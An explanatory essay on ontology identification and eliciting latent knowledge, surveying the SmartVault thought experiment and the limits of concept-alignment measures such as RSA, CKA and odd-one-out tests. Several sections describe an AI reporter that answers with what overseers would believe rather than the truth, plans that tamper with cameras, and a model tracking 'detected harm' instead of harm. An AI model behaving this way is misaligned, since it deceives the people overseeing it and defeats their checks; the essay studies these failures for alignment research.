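# Concept-alignment measures as evidence on the ontology identification problem

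## What ontology identification requires

Ontology identification is the problem of finding which parts of an AI system's internal model of the world correspond to concepts people use, such as "the diamond is in the room", "harm" or "what the user wants". An ontology here is the set of things, properties and relations that a person or system uses to model the world. Two ontologies can describe the same thing in different terms. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a critical review of work on abstraction, gives the example of a computer chip, which an engineer can treat as a mass of electrons, as voltages or as an idealised logic circuit. The voltage model usually predicts the chip's behaviour almost as well as the electron model would, with far fewer variables. But someone who had only the electron model would still have to work out which arrangements of electrons amount to "this output is 1".

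Most human concepts refer to things that nobody observes directly. People infer trees, rocks and other people's moods from the light and sound that reach their eyes and ears. Statisticians call these latent variables, meaning unobserved quantities that a model uses to explain what is observed. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth argues that human values are mostly about latent variables. For example, people want their friends to be happy, which is different from wanting to see them smile.

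Whether something is latent depends on the observer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the planet Neptune. Astronomers inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but it was latent for all of them until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846. An AI system can likewise have access to something its users cannot see. It can also make better use of the same data. For example, a drone's operator may receive all the drone's laser-ranging readings but be unable to identify any objects in them.

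A neural network that predicts well has presumably learned to track some hidden causes, but nobody labels them. Engineers can inspect its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. If the drone's network keeps track of a wall two metres ahead, that information is somewhere among thousands of activations, and no line of code records where. Concept-alignment measures score how far a model's concepts agree with human ones, and a high score looks like progress on ontology identification. How much progress depends on what the correspondence between the model's concepts and ours has to do, and a thought experiment about a diamond vault has shaped much of the discussion of that requirement.

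### The SmartVault

The vault example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of aligning AI systems with human intentions. A building called the SmartVault has sensors and actuators that protect a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a clever robbery, so an AI system operates them.

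The core of that system is a predictor. Given the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, it predicts what the camera will show next if the vault carries out those actions. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good. A second model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure looks for actions whose predicted footage they would judge good.

The search scores plans by the camera footage they produce, so a plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or tampers with the camera, scores as well as one that stops the thief. More cameras and more attentive viewers would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on either, because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat all the sensors at once (a guard who walks in to check counts as one more sensor). They also think it is a bad sign if the owner has to keep buying equipment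 to protect the diamond from the security system itself.

To predict that a tampered camera will go on showing a diamond, the predictor has to take the tampering into account somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a reporter, a component trained to answer human questions, such as "Is the diamond in the room?", from the predictor's internal state. If the reporter answered honestly, the owner could reject bad plans without understanding how they worked. Eliciting latent knowledge is the general problem of getting such honest answers out of a trained model.

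The obvious way to train the reporter is on checkable cases, where people can reliably establish the right answer. Trainers could have a weak AI run the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens, including a few clumsy attempts at tampering. They would reward the reporter for correct answers in these cases and hope it still answers correctly when a strong AI takes over.

### Two reporters with the same training score

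To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a graph of variables with arrows showing which depend on which, and with probabilities attached. They grant that real networks are messier, but argue that a training method that fails on such a simple predictor gives little reason for confidence on a complicated one.

Suppose the predictor has one variable for each position (x, y, z) in space, whose value is whatever occupies that position. The human instead has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". A short procedure can convert the predictor's variables into the human's by searching the positions for the diamond and looking up which of the human's values covers the position where it is found. A function like this,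 from a model's internal variables to human concepts, is called a translation map. A direct translator is a reporter that answers questions by applying the translation map to the values the model has computed.

Another reporter would do just as well in training. It ignores the position variables and uses only the earlier footage, the actions and the predicted footage. It works out what a person who saw these would conclude and gives that as its answer. Christiano and colleagues call it the human simulator. The table gives the two reporters' answers to "Is the diamond in the room?"

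| What happens in the vault | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond on its pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in plain view | The theft, then an empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief visibly tapes a photograph over the lens and takes the diamond | The tape going on, then the photograph | No | No |
| A thief feeds the camera a false picture that no viewer could detect, and takes the diamond | The diamond on its pedestal | No | Yes |

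The first three rows can go into a training set with correct labels, but the last cannot, because the people labelling it would wrongly write "yes". The two reporters therefore score the same on cases people can check, and it is unclear which of them gradient descent (the usual procedure for fitting a network to data) would find. If people mislabel some of the training cases, training favours the wrong reporter, because the human simulator copies the mistakes and scores better than the direct translator.

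Friedl and colleagues have since formalised this worry using a causal influence diagram, a graph that shows which variables affect which, what the agent sees before it acts, and what its reward depends on. In their running example, an AI receives readings of temperature, rainfall and wind and has to say whether the sun was shining. The developers have no measurement of sunshine, so they cannot make the reward depend on it directly, and the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that no strategy that trains on feedback and depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Training may instead produce an agent that simulates the evaluator.

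The theorem is about certainty, so honest reporters might still be common in practice. It also covers only strategies that depend on behaviour, which is a good reason to look at activations. The distinction between the two reporters is also used well outside theory. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes training language models under several grades of oversight at once, describes its problem in those terms.

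### When the two ontologies do not line up

The map from (x, y, z) positions to "inside the SmartVault" is easy to write down. Christiano and colleagues reached the hard version of the problem by asking what would happen if people adopted whichever Bayes net predicted the footage best. That net might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", or it might keep the variables but change what they stand for, which is worse if nobody notices. In either case, people would have excellent predictions but no way to ask about the diamond.

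Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for a special case of eliciting latent knowledge, in which the learned model works by inference in a probabilistic model. That model corresponds in some way to the human one, and the main challenge is to find the correspondence. The Alignment Research Center's summary, *ARC's first technical report*, describes learning this correspondence as the core difficulty. The full report is more cautious, because training might also produce a network that runs its own learning or search process. Christiano and colleagues could not tell whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

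The AI's ontology could sit at a lower level than the human one. For example, the AI might model atoms where people think about rigid bodies and fluids. Christiano and colleagues find this picture useful but unlikely, and they suspect that translation would be comparatively easy if it were true. The translation can still take many steps. To count the people in a room from a model of physical fields, a translator has to build up atoms, then molecules, then solid bodies, then people.

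The AI's ontology could also be at a higher level than ours. One example is a system that makes long-range forecasts from unfamiliar principles about memes and sociology, without referring to what individual people believe or want. Such a system could still predict what a given person would say, which is part of the danger because a human simulator needs only that ability.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is most concerned with a third kind of mismatch, in which the model's reasoning does not divide into abstractions a person would recognise. Rules of thumb about how to think might be mixed with beliefs about the world, or the model might reason from many correlations with no hierarchy among them. The report cites the large language models of 2021, in which researchers recognised some of the structure but could not make sense of much of the rest. It also calls plausible the optimistic view that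 these models mostly use human concepts. Nobody knew enough to be confident, and the argument for the messy case was largely an argument from ignorance.

Christiano and colleagues say they have no precise account of what the translation functions should do or why such functions should exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's model predicts well because it corresponds to reality in some way, that the human's model does too, and that a correct translation would chain the two correspondences together. Without a precise account, anyone who scores a match between the two models has no correct translation to compare it with.

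Their handling of odd cases makes the idea a little more definite. Suppose an AI models the world as constantly changing fields, and someone asks it, "Is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" The AI's model may contain no persisting objects. It should still answer yes, because "it's the same chair" is the person's explanation of why the chair looks as it did before, and in the ordinary case something real corresponds to that explanation. If somebody has swapped the chair for a lookalike, it is plainly wrong to say that nothing has happened to the chair, whatever physics the AI uses.

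Even a mistaken concept can have right and wrong uses. Suppose people blame the flu on miasma, or bad air, while the AI models viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to say that miasma was present, since something real caused the pattern that people use the word to describe. If a poisoner had instead targeted the people on the guest list, the AI should say that there was no miasma. They consider this more a philosophical question than a machine-learning one and would not count a failure here against a method. Other concepts may have no counterpart at all, as in Wentworth's example of a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts.

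### Earlier statements of the problem

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) predates ARC's work by about a decade and is the earliest treatment of the problem that Christiano and colleagues knew of. In de Blanc's example, a programmer gives an agent the goal of keeping a region of space at some temperature, and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces its classical physics with quantum physics, in which atoms are no longer clearly defined objects. De Blanc asks what the agent should now try to do.

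De Blanc built a map φ from the states of the new ontology to the states of the old one. If U assigns a value to each old state, then applying φ and then U assigns a value to each new state. To choose φ, he looked for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that would let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible when a state is translated across, the result of an action is predicted there, and that result is translated back. Both models also had to predict nearly the same sensor readings.

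He tried this on a toy case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and discovers that there are five locations. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The best map from ten runs of a simple search matched the old ends with the new ends and split the new middle location about evenly between the two old middle ones. The agent's goal stayed at the right-hand end, which is the common-sense result.

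Christiano and colleagues think this method would fail in the vault. Suppose a thief has tampered with the sensors so that the true state, X, looks to people exactly like a harmless state, Y. The map that best reproduces the human model's behaviour sends X to Y. So de Blanc's criterion, ten years before anyone had named the human simulator, would have favoured it. (De Blanc had called his method ad hoc and claimed no general solution.)

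In *Diamond maximizer*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) asked how to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as possible, given practically unlimited computing power. He chose diamond because he wanted a goal that wasn't vague. The companion page, Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. The page then shows that this precise definition helps little, because the programmers may not know what carbon is ultimately made of, and even if they do, they may not know how to find carbon in the agent's model.

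The page illustrates the second point with AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computer program that could be generating its sensory input. Some of those programs will predict a webcam's picture very well, but there is no general rule for inspecting an arbitrary program and working out how many diamonds it represents. Restricting the agent to hypotheses built from classical atoms makes the diamonds easy to count, but leads to an absurd result when the agent encounters quantum experiments. It concludes that it lives in a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics, and it tries to maximise diamond outside the simulation.

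One commenter on the page objected that this whole difficulty was an artefact of the toy example. The commenter argued that nobody serious would write "diamond" into an AI's ontology by hand. A system would learn what the word refers to from its perceptions, and could relearn it the same way after a change in physics. Modern networks do learn their concepts from data. But a system that learns a word from what people perceive and say may learn "what people would call a diamond" instead, which is the problem in the form ARC gave it.

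According to Arbital, trouble is likely long before any revolution in physics, because a system may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds at any stage of its training. A match measured on one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next. The page also points out that finer detail creates cases the old concept never had to cover, such as whether carbon-14, with its two extra neutrons, counts as carbon. For "person", a similar case is whether a chimpanzee counts, and the answer depends on values as well as facts. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a University of Tartu thesis, argues that the name covers many separate problems of different difficulty, some involving level of detail and others physical or social context.

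### What two research programmes need

Eliciting latent knowledge requires the right translation map for the particular model. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, however training has shaped the predictor, so good average agreement is weak evidence that a method succeeds. A reporter that is right about ten thousand ordinary nights but wrong about the one undetectable theft has failed. But Christiano and colleagues ask for less than earlier authors did in that they want only "narrow" answers, to straightforward questions whose answers would be clear to anyone who understood what was going on. They think this may be enough for safety, since people who are safe can work out the harder questions later.

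The natural abstraction programme needs something broader. Its hypothesis is that a small summary of a physical system usually holds all the information that matters far away from it, that everyday human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that many different learning systems will arrive at roughly the same ones. If so, human concepts should be recoverable from any good model of the world. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, see plenty of evidence for convergence in practice: babies pick up a word from a handful of examples, and neural networks appear to contain a great deal of structure that people can interpret. They are just as clear that none of this is a guarantee, because two models can make identical predictions about everything observable and use different latent variables to do it. (The natural latents of their title are variables for which translation is certain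 to be possible.)

If a dozen networks of different design all grouped animals much as people do, that would be substantial evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least for animals. It would help very little with ontology identification, because the SmartVault's owner needs a map for one particular predictor, and that map has to work during a robbery. The hypothesis is also more plausible for "tree" than for "harm", since ideas about harm may depend heavily on human instincts and history.

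### Five claims a measured match might support

People who report that a model "has" a human concept can mean quite different things by it. Five claims are worth keeping apart.

- (A) Similarity structures agree. The items that people find alike are the ones the model represents as alike.
- (B) A particular model concept corresponds to a particular human one. Some identifiable feature of the activations goes with "diamond", say, and not with "glass" or "pedestal".
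- (C) The concept can be read from the activations beyond what the input gives away. If the footage shows a thief leaving with the diamond, anyone can tell that it has gone, and reading "gone" from the activations reveals little about the predictor.
- (D) The model uses the concept. Changing the relevant activations on purpose (an intervention) changes what the model does in the way the concept would lead one to expect.
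- (E) The correspondence holds in cases people cannot check.

Claim A can be true without claim B. If people find stabbing, burning and poisoning equally similar, and equally far from everything else, then a mapping that swaps stabbing with burning preserves every similarity and gets both concepts wrong. Claim C can also be true without claim D, since a network can carry information that doesn't affect its output. Together, C and D come close to two of the informal signs Christiano and colleagues use to judge whether a model "knows" a fact: some feature of its computation reliably tracks the fact, and that tracking is part of why the model performs well. Evidence for C and D makes it more credible that the model has knowledge to elicit, but the SmartVault's owner is relying on claim E.

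"Harm" shows how the first four can hold while E fails. Imagine a model that draws up maintenance plans for a city's water supply, and researchers who believe they have found its concept of harm. There are two things the concept might be:

- H: somebody comes to harm.
- V: a careful reviewer, looking at the available records, would conclude that somebody came to harm.

H and V have the same value in every checkable case, because a checkable case is one that reviewers judge correctly. Suppose the researchers have found V. They ask people which incidents are alike and compare the answers with the model's activations. In both, a burst main that floods a hospital is close to a chlorine leak and far from a late invoice, so A holds. One feature of the activations responds to harmful incidents and to little else (B). A probe, a small predictor that learns to read a chosen property from activations,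 detects harm more accurately than the plan's text alone would allow (C). Strengthening the feature makes the model drop plans it would otherwise have proposed, and suppressing it makes the model propose dangerous ones (D).

All of these results would be the same if the feature were H. The human labels for H and V are identical in every case tested, so any score that compares the model with those labels is also identical. The interventions show that the feature affects the model's behavior, but they do not show whether H or V describes the feature, because the researchers interpret the effects using the same checkable cases.

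Then the model considers a plan to use a cheaper pipe lining that slowly releases a toxin. People fall ill fifteen years later, and their doctors attribute the illness to other causes. H is true and V is false, so a model that evaluates plans by V would not flag this one. Anyone who knew the facts would call it harm, so it is not a borderline case like whether carbon-14 counts as "carbon". Christiano and colleagues list ways people can look safe on camera without being safe, from a failed photodetector to actors trained to appear happy. In Wentworth's example, an AI asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds. People rank worlds lower when the news shows mass graves, so the AI learns that they prefer worlds where genocide goes unreported.

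The model may well represent H somewhere too, in which case the researchers have picked the wrong feature. Christiano and colleagues discuss this possibility in the vault example, where a neuron might represent "human thinks there is a diamond". When a single neuron carries each concept, they think its connections to other neurons might identify it. They are much less hopeful when the concept is a complicated function of the model's internals, because a reporter could then make up the structure its examiners are looking for. A more direct test uses cases where a reviewer is wrong and the experimenters know the truth from another source, so that H and V imply different answers. This test can't be used for the pipe lining, because nobody knows the truth in that case.

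## Comparing how humans and models judge similarity

Claim A, that people and a model treat the same items as alike, is the easiest of the five to test. Researchers choose a set of items, ask people which ones are alike, work out from the model's activations which ones it represents as alike, and compare the two patterns. The method is popular because researchers don't first have to find a concept of "dog" or "diamond" inside the network. For the same reason, a high score supports less than one might expect.

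### The odd-one-out task

Much of the recent work uses THINGS, a database of pictures of 1,854 everyday objects. A participant sees three pictures and picks the odd one out, leaving the two they consider most similar. This is less direct than asking for a similarity rating from one to ten, but it avoids differences in how people use rating scales. The third picture also supplies a context, and by varying it over many trials, researchers learn how often people group the same two objects together.

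The THINGS dataset contains 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 online participants. Its 1,854 objects can form just over a billion triplets, so even 4.7 million judgements are a small sample of them.

People often disagree about these triplets, which limits how well any model can predict their answers. Avitan and Golan (2025, *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*) estimated this limit, called the noise ceiling, from 1,000 triplets, each judged by about 30 people. They held out one person's answer, predicted it from the majority of the others, and repeated this for everyone. These predictions were right 67.8% of the time. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time, so a model that scores 60% is about three-quarters of the way from chance to the ceiling.

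### From activations to an answer

To get a model's answer, researchers show it the same pictures and record its activations, usually from a layer near the output. Each picture becomes a list of numbers. The similarity s(a,b) of two pictures is the dot product of their lists, which means multiplying the numbers position by position and adding up the results. A softmax rule then turns the three similarities in a triplet into probabilities. It first computes w(x,y) = exp(s(x,y)/T) for each pair of pictures, and then divides the value for one pair by the total for all three:

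P(a is the odd one out) = w(b,c) ÷ (w(b,c) + w(a,b) + w(a,c))

When b and c are very similar, a is likely to be the odd one out. The temperature T sets how random the answers are.

Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, show a triplet with a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish. Most vision models pick the cat, because they rely more on things like texture and background colour. Here is an invented network with two features that makes the same mistake:

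| Picture | Feature 1: furry, four legs | Feature 2: colour and background |
|---|---|---|
| Fox | 1 | 2 |
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Starfish | 0 | 1 |

The dot products are:

- fox and cat: 1×1 + 2×0 = 1
- fox and starfish: 1×0 + 2×1 = 2
- cat and starfish: 1×0 + 0×1 = 0

With T = 1, the exponentials are 2.72, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The cat is therefore the odd one out with probability 7.39/11.11, or 67%. The starfish gets 24% and the fox 9%. Raising T to 2 makes the probabilities more even, and the cat's drops to 51%.

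If the researcher now doubles feature 1 for every picture, the similarity of fox and cat rises from 1 to 4, and the other two similarities stay the same. The starfish, which people would choose, becomes the odd one out with probability 87%. The researcher has changed only how the features are weighted, not the network itself. Many studies do this on a large scale. They multiply the activations by a matrix W, chosen so that the answers match human ones as closely as possible. Researchers call an evaluation "zero-shot" if it uses the activations as they are and "linear probing" if it fits W first.

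### Three scores for whole patterns

Other measures compare the whole similarity structure. They work on any two representations of the same n items, such as those from two networks, or one from a network and a set of vectors fitted to human judgements. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) defines the common measures, three of which appear very often.

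Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the dissimilarity D(i,j) of every pair of items in each representation and correlates the two lists:

RSA = Spearman correlation of D₁(i,j) with D₂(i,j), over all pairs i < j

Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the values. Suppose people find fox and cat most alike, then fox and starfish, then cat and starfish. The invented network reverses the order of the first two pairs, so the correlation is 0.5 before the reweighting and 1 after it.

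Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also takes account of how large the similarities are. First subtract each feature's average across the items, then let K(i,j) and L(i,j) be the dot products of items i and j in the two representations. In its linear form, with sums over all i and j,

CKA = Σ K(i,j)·L(i,j) ÷ √(Σ K(i,j)² × Σ L(i,j)²)

CKA is 1 when one table of similarities is a multiple of the other. It is close to 0 for unrelated representations when there are many items and few features.

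Nearest-neighbour overlap ignores everything except which items are close together. If N₁(i) and N₂(i) are the k nearest neighbours of item i in the two representations,

overlap = (1/n) × Σ |N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k

With k = 1 and the dot products above, the network and the people agree on the nearest neighbour of the cat and of the starfish (the fox in both cases) but disagree on that of the fox, so the overlap is 2/3. This is only modestly above chance, since the expected overlap for unrelated representations is k/(n − 1), which here is 1/2.

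### Why a score does not pick out a concept

All these scores depend only on how the items relate to each other. Swapping the two feature columns in the table leaves every dot product the same. More generally, if X holds the activations and Q is any rotation, then (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, since QQᵀ is the identity matrix. A network with one neuron for "furry, four legs" and a network that spreads the same information over a thousand neurons can therefore have identical similarity matrices. Even a perfect match doesn't show which direction in the activations stands for which concept, or whether any single direction does.

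Relations can sometimes reveal which item is which, though. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, describe an experiment by Schnaus and colleagues, who tried to match a vision model's image classes to a language model's words using only the relations inside each model. With ten classes they could check every possible pairing, and in the best case they got all ten right. A classifier they built this way, without any labelled pairs, reached 51.1% accuracy on a standard ten-class test where guessing gives 10%. So relations that are irregular enough can at least partly determine the correspondence. The relations between stabbing, burning and poisoning in the earlier example had no such irregularity, so swapping two of them went unnoticed. Even a successful match of this kind only pairs up items, and finding the part of the network that represents each concept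 still requires one-to-one matching.

A further problem for ontology identification is that the correct answer in this task is whatever people say, so a human simulator would get a perfect score. A lookup table would do nearly as well. Avitan and Golan point out that SPoSE and VICE, two sets of object vectors fitted directly to the THINGS judgements, predict those judgements very accurately but cannot process images.

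In the SmartVault, a perfect match between human and model similarity judgments would even be a bad sign. People who watch footage of an undetectable theft will group it with quiet nights, but a predictor that keeps track of the tampering should represent that theft as closer to other thefts.

### How closely models agree with people

On THINGS, off-the-shelf vision models do only a little better than chance. The 20 models that Avitan and Golan tested scored between 37% and 54% zero-shot, and between 51% and 60% with a fitted W.

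The Google DeepMind study *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) examined where people and models disagree. The researchers collected a new set of odd-one-out judgements, called Levels, in which some triplets mix broadly different categories, some stay within one category, and some test where a category ends. They then retrained the models to be more like people. THINGS has too few images to retrain a large model without overfitting, so they fitted a small adapter to one strong vision model. They used the adapted model as a teacher to produce millions of human-like judgements on other images, and trained the other models on those judgements.

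| Kind of triplet | Before retraining | After retraining | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–58%, one model at 63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Some models exceed the human figure because the researchers scored answers against the majority choice, which individual people often don't pick.

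The first row, which covers the most abstract judgements, matters most here. Before retraining, the worst model was barely above chance on them. One ordinary image classifier placed pictures of lizards close to pictures of plants and fruit, apparently because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. "Harm" is a similarly abstract category, since a chlorine leak and a burst main look nothing alike. Retraining fixed most of this, and the gains carried over to new pictures and several other similarity tasks. But the retraining used human-like answers, so the "after" column is poor evidence that networks arrive at human categories by themselves.

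A single score also doesn't show what two representations have in common. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) therefore broke the similarity judgements down into separate dimensions, such as "food-related" or "round", in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*. They found 68 for people and 70 for VGG-16, an older image classifier. Two raters then labelled each dimension as visual, semantic (about what the object is or does), mixed or unclear. Semantic dimensions dominated in people, whereas VGG-16 relied far more on visual and mixed ones. Four other networks showed the same bias. Many of VGG-16's dimensions looked sensible when the researchers inspected them one at a time, and the differences became clear only when they compared them directly with the human dimensions.

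Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison for language models in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*. They asked 77 open models 35,000 questions each about 128 THINGS objects, in the form "Which item is most similar to X: Y or Z?" They used each model's answers to build a 30-dimensional map of the objects. They then rotated, scaled and shifted each map to fit the human map as well as possible, and measured how much of the variation in the human map it explained.

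The strongest predictor of a good fit was instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Wider internal layers and a longer context window also predicted a better fit. Larger models fit better on average, but size was not a significant predictor once the regression included the other factors. Training on images as well as text was associated with a slightly worse fit. The researchers repeated the analysis with 213 emotion words and found broadly similar predictors.

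These studies compare answers rather than activations. Studdiford and colleagues chose this approach because nobody knows which layer to compare across so many architectures, and because it gives people and models much the same test. But it makes the instruction-tuning result hard to interpret. A model that is bad at answering questions in the required format will produce a poor map whatever its concepts are like, and agreement with people correlated with scores on an instruction-following benchmark (r = 0.68).

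Two other results suggest that this kind of agreement doesn't require much of a world model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fitted the human map less well than some open models with much lower benchmark scores. FastText, which gives each word a fixed vector based on the words it appears with, did notably well despite being far smaller than any of the language models. Its vectors can place "diamond" near "ruby", but they contain no information about whether a particular diamond has left the room.

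### Can the best fit identify the right model?

If two models both predict human judgements well, researchers would like to infer that the better predictor is also more human-like internally. Avitan and Golan tested this inference in a setting where they knew the right answer.

They took 20 vision models and fitted a matrix W for each to 4.5 million human judgements. They also adjusted each model's temperature so that its answers were as variable as people's. Then they used one of the fitted models to simulate human answers to new triplets. They fitted all 20 models from scratch to these simulated answers, including the model that had produced them, and tested how well each predicted held-out answers. If the method works, the model that produced the answers should predict them best.

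With a few thousand training triplets, the true source won less than 20% of the time. With 100,000, a typical number for a small-scale experiment of this kind, it won less than half the time. Accuracy levelled off below 80% even with 4.2 million triplets, though picking one of the 20 models at random would be right only 5% of the time. The errors were systematic, and one model, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, often beat the true source. With ten more models added, accuracy levelled off at about 70%, and even the type of training, such as image classification or matching images with text, was identified correctly only 73.7% of the time.

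The toy network shows how this can happen. It began with the wrong weighting of its two features, and doubling one of them gave human-like answers. It now gives the same answer on the triplet as a network that had the human weighting all along. A full matrix W for a layer of 1,024 units has over a million adjustable numbers, and it can mix features as well as rescale them. In the experiment, fitting made the models' similarity structures more alike, and the models it changed most were the hardest to recover. The number of adjustable parameters did not explain the result, since recovery was no better when every model had the same number.

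The obvious remedy is to allow less fitting, but Avitan and Golan found that this involves a trade-off. Zero-shot comparison made the models easier to tell apart but much worse at predicting people's judgments, and each step towards a full W partly reversed both effects. A large vision transformer scored 53.7% zero-shot and the CLIP model 47.8%, compared with 59.3% and 59.6% after full fitting.

Real comparisons are harder than these simulations because the true source is a human mind, which none of the candidate models is. The simulations cover only this task and this set of models, but they are good evidence against treating a fitted score as a measure of how human-like a model's own organisation is. A good fit does show that the activations contain enough information to reproduce human judgements after some reweighting.

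### Are all models converging?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even between vision and language models, because they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. If this were true, it would support the idea of natural abstractions and be encouraging for ontology identification, because researchers might need to solve the problem only once.

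Gröger and colleagues found that much of the evidence came from the way people had measured similarity. One problem is that width inflates the scores. Two sets of random, unrelated features should have a CKA of about zero, but the score is higher when there are many features and few items, and reaches about 0.5 when there are as many features as items. More capable models tend to be wider, so their scores rise even if nothing else changes. Depth also inflates the scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. For models with 24 and 32 layers, that is the highest of 768 scores, which will be high partly by luck.

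Their correction is simple enough that anyone running such a measurement should probably use it. Shuffle the items in one model, so that the picture of a dog now goes with the caption for a bridge, and recompute the score. Repeat this a couple of hundred times, searching over all the layers each time if that is how the real score was produced. Take the threshold τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

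(score − τ) ÷ (1 − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ

A raw CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 therefore becomes 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. Before calibration, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the other global measures also lost their upward trends. Nearest-neighbour overlap hardly changed, and its correlation stayed near 0.85. Its chance level with k = 10 is only about 1%, whatever the model's width. As the language models became more capable, they shared more nearest neighbours with the vision models, but the distances between those neighbours did not become more similar. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. Tests with video models showed the same pattern.

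So some convergence is real, at least among these models, but its cause is a separate question. Ramidi and Scharp accept that different systems share much of their geometry but reject the conclusion that this reflects a fundamental level of reality. The shared geometry could come from the algorithms that produce the representations, from how human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth, where people collected all the data. For someone who only wants to find human concepts in a model trained on human data, the second and third explanations would be almost as good as the Platonic one. They would be less reassuring about a system that had learned mainly from sensors or simulations. None of the 204 comparisons involved a human, so they are evidence that models agree with each other, which is not enough to establish claim A.

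### How a high score can hide differences

*Dogs aren't Cars* (2026), a winning entry in a competition on representational alignment, argues that when test items span many categories, CKA largely measures models' shared ability to tell those categories apart. In a test set of ten categories with ten pictures each, 91% of the 4,950 pairs of pictures cross a category boundary, and any two models that can tell dogs from cars will agree about most of those pairs. In the paper's comparisons of vision models, the ones that matched each other best had the lowest capacity. The proposed explanation is that small models can't represent anything beyond the category structure that the task demands. When the test used only dog breeds, agreement about broad categories no longer contributed to the score, and differences between architectures became visible.

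The strength of a feature also matters. Suppose a network represents whether a scene is indoors with strength 3 and whether someone in it is in danger with strength 1, and the two features are unrelated. Dot products square these strengths, so "indoors" counts nine times as much. The network's CKA is 9/√82, or 0.99, with a network that represents only "indoors", and 0.11 with one that represents only danger. A researcher who relied on CKA would conclude that the indoors-only network was missing almost nothing, even though it doesn't represent danger at all.

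This is a particular worry because how strongly a network represents a feature doesn't indicate how important the feature is. Avitan and Golan cite work by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues in which networks represented simple features more strongly than complex ones, even after learning both equally well. Whether a scene is indoors is a fairly simple feature, while whether someone is in danger depends on who is there, what they are doing and what is about to happen.

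Networks can also match on these scores while their neurons divide up the work differently. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) showed this in an ICML workshop paper, *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, using small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They trained one group normally and the other with an added penalty that pushed neurons to specialise in particular digits. Both groups recognised about 98.5% of digits. Measured against normal networks, the normal group had an average RSA of 0.958 and the specialised group 0.961, and CKA was 0.976 for both. A measure of how the neurons themselves were organised was 0.958 for the normal group but 0.502 for the specialised group.

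The specialised networks were also worse at recognising heavily blurred digits (28% against 32%). This is a direct example of two systems that look the same on ordinary inputs, by these measures, but behave differently on unusual ones. However, the gap is small, and recognising digits is very different from modelling a vault.

### What unfitted, calibrated scores can show

The measures still have some value. Bertram and colleagues say explicitly that their results limit what such scores can support but do not invalidate them. Much of the trouble comes from fitting, uncorrected chance levels and badly chosen items, all of which a careful researcher can address.

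A model that predicts human judgements without any fitting is unlikely to do so by accident. Measures that allow little or no fitting have also done fairly well in tests where the right answer was known. In the studies that Avitan and Golan review, CKA matched corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starting points, where more flexible measures had failed. In another study it ranked the true architecture highest whenever that architecture was among the candidates, although it was poor at identifying the right family of architectures when the true architecture was missing. RSA without fitting has distinguished brain areas using realistically noisy recordings. With the shuffling correction, unrelated representations score above zero at most 5% of the time, so a positive score is good evidence that two representations share some structure.

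Human-like similarity structure also appears to have practical benefits. After Muttenthaler and colleagues retrained their models, accuracy at learning new categories from one example each improved in 32 of 40 cases. Accuracy on images chosen to fool classifiers also rose, by up to 9.5 percentage points. People can still label these images, but they are harder than the ones used to support most claims of agreement.

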